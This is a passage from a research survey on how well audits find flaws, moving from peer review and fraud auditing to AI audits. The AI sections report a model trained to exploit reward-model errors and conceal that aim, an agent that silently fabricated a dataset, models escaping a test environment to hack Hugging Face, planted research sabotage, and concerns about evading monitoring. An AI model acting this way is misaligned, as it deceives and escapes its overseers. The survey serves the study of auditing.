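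Training also made reviewers more willing to reject. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers. For the third, 91% of the self-taught group did, compared with 74% of untrained reviewers. Every paper in the experiment deserved rejection, so the results can't show whether training improved reviewers' judgment or only made them harsher. Harsher reviewers would also wrongly reject more good papers.

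The training helped less than the trainees expected. Of those who attended the workshops, 81% thought their reviews would improve. Editors rated the reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. On the second paper, the self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the untrained group, less than the 0.4 points the researchers had set in advance as a worthwhile difference. On the third paper, the three groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

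Pooling other experiments does little to change this conclusion. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) collected 22 randomised trials, five of which tested training through workshops, teaching packages or feedback from editors. Training did not improve the quality of reviews. The trials were mostly small and lost many participants. One began with 150 reviewers but could analyse only 22. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) found ten trials and reached a similar conclusion, though most of the evidence was of low certainty.

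Nearly all of these trials measured how highly someone rated the review or how complete the final manuscript was. Both are poor substitutes for the share of errors found, because a courteous, well-organised review can miss the fatal error. Cochrane had only one trial that measured error detection, with 418 reviewers. Trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. The gain was small but probably real, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.9 errors. The claim that training does not help reviewers find flaws therefore rests on little evidence, although a single day of training clearly does not turn an average reviewer into a good one.

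Deeper knowledge seems to matter more. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in statistics or epidemiology wrote better reviews. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers resolved far more silent defects than beginners. Neither comparison was an experiment, so the groups may also have differed in ways other than knowledge.

There is better evidence for adding a reviewer who already has the relevant knowledge. *Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles* describes a trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal, that compared using a checklist with adding an expert. Suggesting a reporting guideline to the reviewers raised manuscripts' quality scores by 0.9 points, which could have been due to chance, and adding a statistician raised them by 5.5 points. Some of the gain from adding a statistician may have come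 simply from having another reviewer.

In a short course, practice with known answers may be more useful than lectures. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes testing reviewers on specially prepared manuscripts so that trainers can measure how accurately each person identifies problems. The COBPeer module gave its users this kind of practice, but everyone who used the tool also took the module, so the study cannot separate the effect of the practice from that of the tool.

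### When a checklist reassures

Financial auditors have long used lists of "red flags", warning signs that a company's managers may be falsifying its accounts. These include pressure to meet profit targets and evidence that managers have lied. In an experiment Pincus published in 1989, auditors who filled in a red-flag questionnaire considered a wider range of signs than those who worked without one, but they were worse at recognising the case that involved fraud.

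A later experiment had similar results. Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors material on a company that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had charged with fraud. Auditors who used a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. Those given a standard programme of audit procedures planned less effective tests for fraud than those who designed their own.

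One likely reason is that unremarkable answers dilute alarming ones. Suppose a company gives reassuring answers to 27 of the 30 questions on a questionnaire. An auditor who thinks in terms of the total sees a company that is 90% clean. But if another answer reveals that the finance director lied to the previous auditors, the total is misleading, because honest and dishonest companies alike could give most of the 27 reassuring answers. A long questionnaire produces a lot of irrelevant information. Experiments by Hackenbrack (1992) and others found that senior auditors lowered their estimates of fraud risk when they were shown such information, even without a questionnaire.

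The choice of items on a checklist also affects the rating. *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments* describes an experiment in which 89 auditors each used one of two guides. Both guides covered the "fraud triangle" of risk factors, and one added a fourth factor, whether the manager had the ability to commit the fraud. Auditors with the longer guide gave higher risk ratings. Higher ratings are more cautious, but a guide that raised every rating would not help auditors tell dishonest companies from honest ones.

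A risk rating from an earlier stage of an audit can affect how sceptical auditors are later. In *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism*, auditors led to expect a low risk of fraud were less sceptical than those who knew nothing about the risk, and those led to expect a moderate or high risk were more sceptical. Senior auditors, however, were no more sceptical after a high rating than after none. If this holds more widely, a mistaken "low risk" label could do more harm among experienced reviewers than a correct "high risk" label does good.

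Structured guidance can help auditors detect fraud when it makes them reason about the warning signs instead of counting them. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment that prompted auditors to connect each red flag and any odd figures in the accounts to what the managers were trying to achieve. Auditors given the prompt identified more of the ways the managers were likely to be committing fraud.

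These experiments mostly measured risk ratings or plans rather than whether people missed a fraud by the end of an audit. But they do show that a checklist can make people more thorough but less accurate.

### Which flaws suit a checklist

A checklist works best for a type of flaw that someone has seen before, can describe in a line and can point to the place where it would be visible. In the COBPeer study, performance on individual items fell off quickly when one of these conditions was not met.

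| What the novices checked | Flaws caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authors report the trial's registration? | 16 of 18 (89%) | 5 of 101 (5%) |
| Did they change the main outcome after registering it? | 22 of 36 (61%) | 19 of 83 (23%) |
| Did they report the treatment's harms fully? | 69 of 71 (97%) | 44 of 48 (92%) |

Registration is close to an ideal checklist item because the details are either in the manuscript or not. To spot a changed outcome, a reviewer has to compare the manuscript with a separate record and decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing. The novices flagged the reporting of harms as incomplete in 113 of the 119 manuscripts, so their verdict carried almost no information. The tool counted this item as incomplete if a single point was missing, whereas the experts objected only to gaps that would seriously hinder someone trying to use the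 results.

More specific checklist items require less knowledge from the reviewer, but they are also easier to automate. "Does the code use a secure method to protect passwords?" does not help a reviewer who thinks that MD5 is secure. "Does the code use MD5?" would help almost anyone, but a simple program could check this faster and without lapses, and the question would not catch the next outdated method. Human reviewers are most useful for items that need some judgement, and for those items a checklist can only tell them where to apply it.

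Other flaws aren't visible in any single place. Two parts of a program may each be correct and still fail together, or a study may answer a different question from the one in its title. A checklist can include a general item such as "Is the design suitable for the question?", but that amounts to asking the reviewer to redo the whole review.

The fear that a checklist narrows the search to its own items is reasonable but largely untested in these experiments. The security experiment had nothing to find outside the checklist, and the COBPeer study counted only items on its checklist. The best evidence for the fear comes from the radiologists and fingerprint analysts who overlooked a gorilla while concentrating on something else. One sensible precaution is to read the material without the list first, then use the list to catch omissions. While preparing their experiment, Braz and colleagues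 asked two security engineers to work in this order, and each found both vulnerabilities. However, they were only two people, both specialists, and none of the experiments compared the two orders.

How far these findings apply to AI audits depends on what the auditor is examining. Code written by an AI agent is the closest match, since reviewing it is much like the task in the security experiment. A prompt to look for a particular type of flaw should help there too, provided the reviewer would recognise the flaw. But the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had a written list of requirements and still missed most of the silent defects. The list described what the code should do, but they had to work out for themselves which test would reveal that it didn't.

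Compliance checks suit a tool like COBPeer because their questions have short answers in predictable places, such as whether an employer has posted its bias audit and whether the summary covers sex, race and ethnicity. Checklists that require an answer to every question have the best record in this kind of work, though no one has shown that New York City's reviewers would have matched the state's count if they had used their workbook.

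The evidence is least helpful for audits of a model's behaviour. A peer reviewer can read the whole paper, including the planted errors, but a model's flaw may appear only in response to certain inputs, so the auditor has to provoke it. A checklist for such an audit is a list of behaviours to test for, compiled from known failures. It can make sure that no one forgets to test for flattery or gender bias, but it cannot include a behaviour that no one has thought of. Completing it may also leave the auditor more confident than the tests justify, as the red-flag lists seem to have done with fraud.

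## How do an auditor's access and independence change what is found?

An auditor with access to training data, internal workings or logs can look for a flaw without having to trigger it, and in two experiments such access made a large difference. The auditor must also be willing to report the flaw, which depends partly on who chooses and pays them. The best evidence on this comes from factories in India.

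### The hidden objective

Developers usually train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that scores the chatbot's answers in imitation of human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, which a chatbot can learn to exploit. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues built an auditing game around this weakness. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this aim.

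Four teams investigated the model without knowing what its training had involved. Only three received a representative sample of the training data. After some open-ended investigation, the organisers told every team about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team then had to explain what caused it and list the model's other behaviours that had the same cause.

The three teams with the data succeeded. They chatted with the model and asked it to rate its own personality (its score for sycophancy was 8.5 out of 10). They also studied its internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which separate that activity into "features" that people can often interpret. These methods led them to a very small set of training documents that described the reward-model errors. They could then read the whole list, or ask the model directly for all the information it had about the errors. On the best-performing team,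 one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes.

The team without the data failed to diagnose the problem, but one team's failure is weak evidence, and the game favored anyone who had the data. The documents fully explained the flaw, and Anthropic warns that auditors cannot expect this in real life. The documents also contained the list of errors required for a correct answer.

The best team found the documents by looking inside the model. It gave the model a phrase about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the features it activated. But the researchers later found the documents just as easily by using the same phrase to search the training data by meaning, so the team could have succeeded without looking inside the model.

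White-box access helped more when the auditor started from a specific odd behavior. For example, when the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, searching the data for similar text only turned up more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. By switching those features on and off, the researchers showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

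*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) describes a similar test model based on Llama 3.3 70B, released with its training data so that anyone could practise on it. The researchers tried two black-box techniques that had occasionally made the original model reveal something about reward-model errors, one in 1.2% of samples and the other in 11.4%. Even a 1.2% rate would give an auditor about a 70% chance of getting at least one revealing answer in 100 independent samples. With the new model, both rates were close to zero. One internal feature was active when the model exploited the errors, but the researchers ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

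An auditor who had only black-box access and got 100 innocent answers could not tell whether the model was sound or the technique had failed. Researchers have also proved that companies can manipulate some black-box audits.

### The finished paper or the full record

Some AI systems carry out research by themselves, from the first idea to the written paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In one run, Agent Laboratory made up a data set instead of using the one it had been given. The logs showed that it did this to speed up the work, but the paper did not mention the change, so a peer reviewer with only the paper could not have noticed it.

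To measure how much logs and code help an auditor, the researchers assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without. The auditor, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, received rules describing the flaw and had to say whether each project contained it. In one condition it saw only the task description and the finished paper, and in the other it also saw the logs and code.

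| Flaw in the research | Hit rate, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Hit rate, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test data sets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of performance measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Only the best of many results reported | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
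| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Accuracy, the share of all projects judged correctly, rose from 51.4% to 74.0%. Half of the projects were flawed, so the auditor with only the paper did about as well as random guessing.

A false-alarm rate of 30% is still high. If one project in 20 had a given flaw, only about 12% of the flags raised with full access would be correct. About 5% of the flags raised from the paper alone would be correct, the same as if projects were picked at random.

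The way the researchers planted some of the flaws may exaggerate the benefit of access. The two systems rarely or never let test data into training, so the researchers added this flaw by changing the code and logs. They do not mention changing the papers. If a paper contained no trace of the flaw, an auditor who saw only the paper would have to guess. The result for selective reporting is harder to explain this way, because both systems already tended to favour experiments that did well on the test data. The hit rate for that flaw doubled with almost no change in false alarms.

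The experiment also can't show how much people would gain from the same records. A human auditor needs time to read them, and the auditors in the research-sabotage study did only slightly better than guessing even with detailed records. Deliberate sabotage may, however, be harder to spot than other flaws.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

In a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI gave outside auditors far more than the public information most outside auditors work from. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them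 devices that could not leave the premises.

The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. METR had published a similar review of Anthropic's monitoring in March, in which one staff member also found several in three weeks. Both companies had therefore missed flaws that one or two outsiders could find in less than a month. Neither review can establish what share of the existing flaws the reviewers found.

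A standard pre-release test would probably not have been enough to examine such a system. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) raised the concern that further training might simply make models better at evading monitoring. It wrote that evaluators could not rule this out in a traditional pre-release test because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

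OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, so their findings may not describe the current version well.

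More access also means more material to read. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers investigated, spending a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

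In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months inside the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

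Because of these terms, Apollo's readers know more about what is missing than readers of the pilot's summary did. Critics still say the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company can choose which staff the assessors speak to and, in many cases, approves each member of the assessors' teams. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

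### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In many industries, companies hire the auditors who check them. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client, and one with a reputation for leniency may gain others. Economists tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit each plant three times a year and measure pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater.

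Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on an experiment with 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half of the plants, chosen at random, went on hiring and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
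- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the others 40,000 or 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. For particulates, a major air pollutant, auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

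Across all pollutants, plants under the old system appeared to comply 29 percentage points more often in the audits than in the engineers' readings. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the auditors' skill can't explain the improvement. Under the old system, some auditors probably didn't take all the readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost an estimated 40,000. A low price can therefore lead auditors to miss problems because they never check for them.

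Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. Six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues suggest that plants expected the regulator to receive more truthful reports and wanted to avoid penalties.

The project also tested more frequent inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a preliminary analysis in which raising government inspections from about two to four a year produced more citations for violations but no statistically significant fall in pollution. The estimated effect was a drop of about 0.1 standard deviations, so a modest benefit remains possible. The researchers attribute the lack of a clear fall to the several steps that still separate an inspection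 from a penalty.

The researchers introduced the changes to auditing as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The researchers also expect each change to depend on the others. For example, random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to cover the work, and higher pay without rechecks leaves room for bribes. Weaker evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, suggests that the accuracy payments in the second year helped.

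AI auditors may be less dishonest than the auditors in Gujarat, but many of their judgements are harder to verify. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but there is no standard instrument for measuring a model's hidden objective. The rechecks would be easiest to apply to AI tests that another team can repeat exactly, such as comparing a hiring tool's scores for men and women.

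### The dispute over private AI auditors

Several American proposals would have private organisations, licensed by the government, check advanced AI. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, is an early version. The government would set the outcomes it wants, and private regulators would work out the technical requirements for achieving them. These regulators would compete for clients, but each would have to show that its approach achieved the outcomes. The government could suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that failed.

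Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that outsiders can learn little under the present arrangement. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public heard about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at Anthropic only because companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic itself found its incidents only months later, in its records. Freedman and Hadfield argue that aircraft makers do not decide alone whether a plane is fit to fly, and public companies do not sign off their own accounts. They add that licensed verifiers would build up expertise outside the AI companies and give insurers a trusted basis for judging the risks.

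Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model. Fathom (2026) argues that competition would let verifiers improve their methods as the technology changes, whereas a law prescribing particular tests would soon become outdated. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July that would require developers of the most capable models to submit to review by licensed verifiers. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September.

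Two California laws signed in September 2026 create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary licence for verification organisations, but do not require companies to have an audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had major responsibility at the client company for the system being audited. These rules still let companies choose their own auditors, whereas the Gujarat experiment took that choice away.

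The policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks a market of this kind would reward leniency. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency would not give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. The agencies had government approval too, but strictness would have cost them business immediately, while any punishment for bad ratings was years away and never large enough to threaten them.

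Scholl expects AI companies to shop around in the same way, and doubts that their customers would stop them. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code because they might die in a fire. A company that buys an AI system may prefer a lenient audit and more features, since other people would bear much of the harm if something went wrong. Assigning verifiers at random would prevent shopping around, but in Scholl's view it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive better methods. Without random assignment, he argues, verifiers would do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost.

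The results from Gujarat support the first half of this argument. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who produced false reports on a large scale even though the regulator could disqualify them for it. The threat of losing a licence may therefore be weak unless someone regularly checks the auditors' work. Such checking is especially hard for audits of catastrophic risk, because the clearest proof that an auditor was wrong would be the catastrophe itself.

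Auditors who are assigned at random can still have a reason to improve. In Gujarat, the most accurate auditors earned more in the second year, so they competed on accuracy instead of on price or leniency. It is unknown whether this would also lead auditors to invent better methods, since everyone in Gujarat used the same standard procedures.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the same concern as Scholl about developers paying their own auditors, but proposes a different remedy, compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money. Freedman and Hadfield, however, think insurers cannot price catastrophic AI risks until independent verifiers exist to assess them.

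Paying AI auditors for accuracy would require some audits with known answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Similarly, a regulator could secretly include test models, some with seeded flaws and some sound, among the systems that auditors examine. The auditors' pay or licences could then depend on their hit and false-alarm rates, although success at finding planted flaws would not guarantee success at finding natural ones.

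## How much do more time and more reviewers add?

When auditors searched records of AI research for planted flaws, an extra hour each improved their results only slightly. Adding more auditors helped more, but they tended to miss the same flaws, so the gain was smaller than it would have been if their misses were independent.

### Ninety minutes per project

These results come from the research-sabotage study, in which Shenoy and colleagues had 25 people carry out 104 audits of 22 records of AI safety experiments. Ten records were honest attempts to answer a research question, and the other 12 contained 33 planted flaws meant to produce a misleading answer. Three to six people audited each record separately, and they were told there was a 50% chance that it was sabotaged.

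The auditors received the final report, the code, logs of the researcher's commands and file changes, and two audits written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. They could also use any AI agent released by 1 June 2026 and rerun experiments with no limit on computing. Each audit lasted 90 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for experiments or writing up. Every 30 minutes, auditors recorded how likely they thought sabotage was and made five guesses about what was wrong, each with a proposed fix.

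At 30 minutes the AUROC was 0.51, hardly better than guessing. It rose to 0.56 at 60 minutes and 0.59 at 90, where the plausible range was 0.37 to 0.77. The plausible range for the change between 30 and 90 minutes runs from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.24, so the extra time may not have helped. Even at 0.59, nearly all of the auditors' flags would be false alarms if sabotage were rare.

Finding the specific flaws was also hard. Auditors had 155 opportunities to identify a planted flaw, counting each flaw once for every person who audited its record. A full identification had to be precise enough for the proposed fix to work.

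| Time spent | Fully identified | Partly identified | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22 | 11 | 122 |
| 60 minutes | 27 | 8 | 120 |
| 90 minutes | 27 | 14 | 114 |

Of the 33 distinct flaws, 16 were ones that no human auditor identified even partly.

Between 30 and 90 minutes, auditors identified 19 flaws they had missed at first, but they also lost 11 that they had identified at least partly, so the net gain was small. Some of these losses may reflect inconsistent grading. Others may have come from the report format, which allowed exactly five guesses, so a new idea had to replace an old one. Auditors who kept a list of all their early suspicions would lose fewer correct ones, but someone would have to check a longer list.

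Ninety minutes is not long to examine a project that may have taken up to two weeks, and the study cannot show what auditors would have achieved in a full day. In an earlier experiment, described in Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, human auditors had two hours and reached an AUROC of 0.68. They still said that this was not a lot of time. The two experiments used different material, so the extra half hour doesn't explain the better result.

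The strongest AI auditors probably did better than the people. Shenoy and colleagues gave one point for a full identification and half a point for a partial one, then averaged over the 33 flaws. People scored 21.9%, compared with 37.1% for Claude Fable 5.1, 32.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 31.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable and Astra also had higher AUROCs, of 0.73 and 0.74. With so few projects, chance could account for any of these differences. The conditions also differed, because the people could run experiments and the AI auditors could not, while Fable and Astra were newer than any model the people could use.

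### What several reviewers should find

Suppose each reviewer has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw. The probability that one reviewer misses it is 1 − *p*. If the reviewers' misses are independent, meaning that one person's miss makes another's no more likely, the probability that all *n* reviewers miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability that at least one of them finds it is therefore

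1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.219, two reviewers should find 1 − 0.781², or 39%, of the flaws. The sabotaged records averaged 4.6 audits each, which should raise the figure to about 68%. Shenoy and colleagues measured the actual gain by taking the best grade each flaw received from any auditor in the group.

| Audits per record | Expected if misses were independent | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
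| 2 | 39% | 33.9% |
| All (4.6 on average) | 68% | 47.0% |

The comparison is rough because the score includes half credit and so isn't strictly a probability. Counting only full identifications avoids this problem and gives a similar result. An auditor had a 17.4% chance of fully identifying the average flaw, so the formula predicts that at least one auditor would fully identify nearly 60% of the flaws. The auditors fully identified 14 of the 33, or 42%.

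Even so, a second auditor raised the score by more than half. Several short audits could also be better than one long one. In the same data, three 30-minute audits together scored 39.0% on major flaws (those that would seriously distort a conclusion if left unfixed), while one 90-minute audit scored 25.2%.

That comparison favours the short audits in several ways. Three reports contain 15 guesses instead of five, and the 90-minute limit did not include the time spent writing them. The auditors also knew they would have 90 minutes, so they may have spent the first 30 differently than someone who had only 30. A fair test would randomly assign people to short or long audits and count all the hours.

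Pooling also requires somebody to recognise the correct diagnoses, which the researchers could do because they had the answer key. Among the guesses about sabotaged projects for which auditors gave a confidence level, 64 matched a planted flaw and 195 did not. The auditors' confidence was little help in telling these apart, with a median of 30% for the guesses that matched and 20% for the others.

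*A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) studied ordinary code review in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. It found initial signs that reviews by more than two people were better at catching security problems. But the study was observational, and changes that look risky may attract more reviewers.

The formula can also help auditors decide how many items to audit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people still understand the research that AI produces for them. If 25% of contributions would fail such a check, 17 randomly chosen audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, since 1 − 0.75¹⁷ is about 0.99. This assumes that an audit always detects a failure. If audits detected only half of failures, the chance would fall to 90%, and reaching 99% would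 take 35 audits.

### Why reviewers miss the same flaws

The formula is too optimistic partly because flaws differ in difficulty. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding any given flaw in one half of the flaws, and nobody can find the other half. A single reviewer then finds 20% of all the flaws on average. The middle column below shows the formula's results using that average, and the right-hand column shows what would actually happen.

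| Reviewers | Formula with *p* = 20% | Actual share found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 49.7% |

Extra reviewers find more of the ordinary flaws, but the total can never pass 50%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) generalizes this. If all reviewers miss the same share *γ* of the flaws, and each independently misses any other flaw with probability *q*, then the share that escapes *n* reviewers is *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*ⁿ. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change *γ*.

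The research audits show a similar pattern, though the division is less clean. In one record with three major flaws, four of the five auditors fully identified the same flaw and the fifth partly identified it. None identified either of the other two. The auditors cannot have stopped after their first find, since each had to make five guesses.

Reviewers may also share a blind spot, so a flaw that is hard for them to find could be easy for somebody with different knowledge or tools. In the research audits, everyone who worked on a record could read the same AI-written audits of it, which could have focused them all on the same possible flaws. But people also overlooked or rejected good leads. The Opus 4.8 audits they were given fully identified one flaw that no human auditor reported even partly.

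In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program. The computer would run all the versions and use the majority's answer, so a mistake would matter only if most versions shared it. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested the assumption that the versions would fail independently. According to Ganssle, 27 programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and many of the versions failed on the same inputs when the researchers ran a million tests on each. The researchers rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. The programmers were writing code rather than reviewing it, but people who find the same part of a problem difficult could well make the same mistake in either task.

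AI models share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A standard measure of this overlap is the effective number of judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, it is about 2.2. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent ones.

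Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap in their errors but does not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, or when they are individually more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten models was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and differences in model family or prompt style did not explain the shared errors.

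Reviewers sometimes all miss a flaw because they all lack the same information. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an AI auditor review 110 short programs that had passed their visible tests but failed a set of hidden ones. One reading caught 10.7% of them, and eight separate readings together caught 30.0%. Eight statistically independent readings would have caught about 60%. Three sets of AI auditors all missed the flaws in 57 of the programs. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the written specification did not settle what the program should do in the case that failed. Reviewers can't be expected to reliably notice that a program breaks an unwritten rule, however many times they read it.

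Repeated audits can also keep finding small problems without establishing whether the system works as a whole. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an AI-written version of *make*, a tool that builds software from source code. The auditors accepted it after more than 20 rounds of auditing and repair, yet it could still build little more than a simple C program. Trying to build a few real projects would have exposed this much sooner.

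Whether to add another reviewer of the same kind or a different kind therefore depends on why the first ones missed the flaw. The research audits give some support for mixing people and AIs. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that every human auditor had missed, and people fully identified one that every AI had missed. On major flaws, a person paired with Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, which was better than two people (37.9%) but below two audits by Fable (55.9%). When Shenoy and colleagues pooled every human and AI report, 13 of the 33 flaws were still not fully identified.

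### More reviewers, more false alarms

If one reviewer's suspicion is enough to flag an item, each additional reviewer adds another chance of a false alarm. In Dong's experiment, the eight readings that caught 30.0% of the defective programs also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Twenty readings by three sets of AI auditors caught 48.2% but flagged 36.0% of the correct programs.

A team can limit false alarms by requiring its auditors to agree. In the research audits, auditors put the chance of sabotage at 50% or more in 55% of audits of sabotaged projects and 35% of audits of honest ones. If three such auditors made independent errors, the team's results would depend heavily on how it combined their judgments.

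| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor alone | 55% | 35% |
| Any of three flags the project | 91% | 72% |
| At least two of three flag it | 57% | 28% |
| All three flag it | 16% | 4% |

A majority vote among three auditors would slightly improve both rates, but it would triple the hours of work. The improvement would be even smaller if the auditors tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote also works badly for individual flaws, because it would throw out a correct diagnosis that only one auditor had made.

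Extra reviewers are much more useful when their findings are easy to check. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) used AI agents to run 24 audits of one software library. The agents reported 838 findings, and an AI judge rated only one false. A short program can trigger many of these bugs, so a maintainer can check them without trusting the auditor. The 24 audits cost $87 in total and found 51 distinct defects that were not already public, 15 of which appeared in only one audit.

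The agents also stopped before using up their budgets, so a larger budget alone would probably have made little difference. But setting a target number of findings consistently led the cheaper of the two models to discover more unknown defects. A target like this could lead people to pad their reports unless someone checked each finding.

### Estimating what everyone missed

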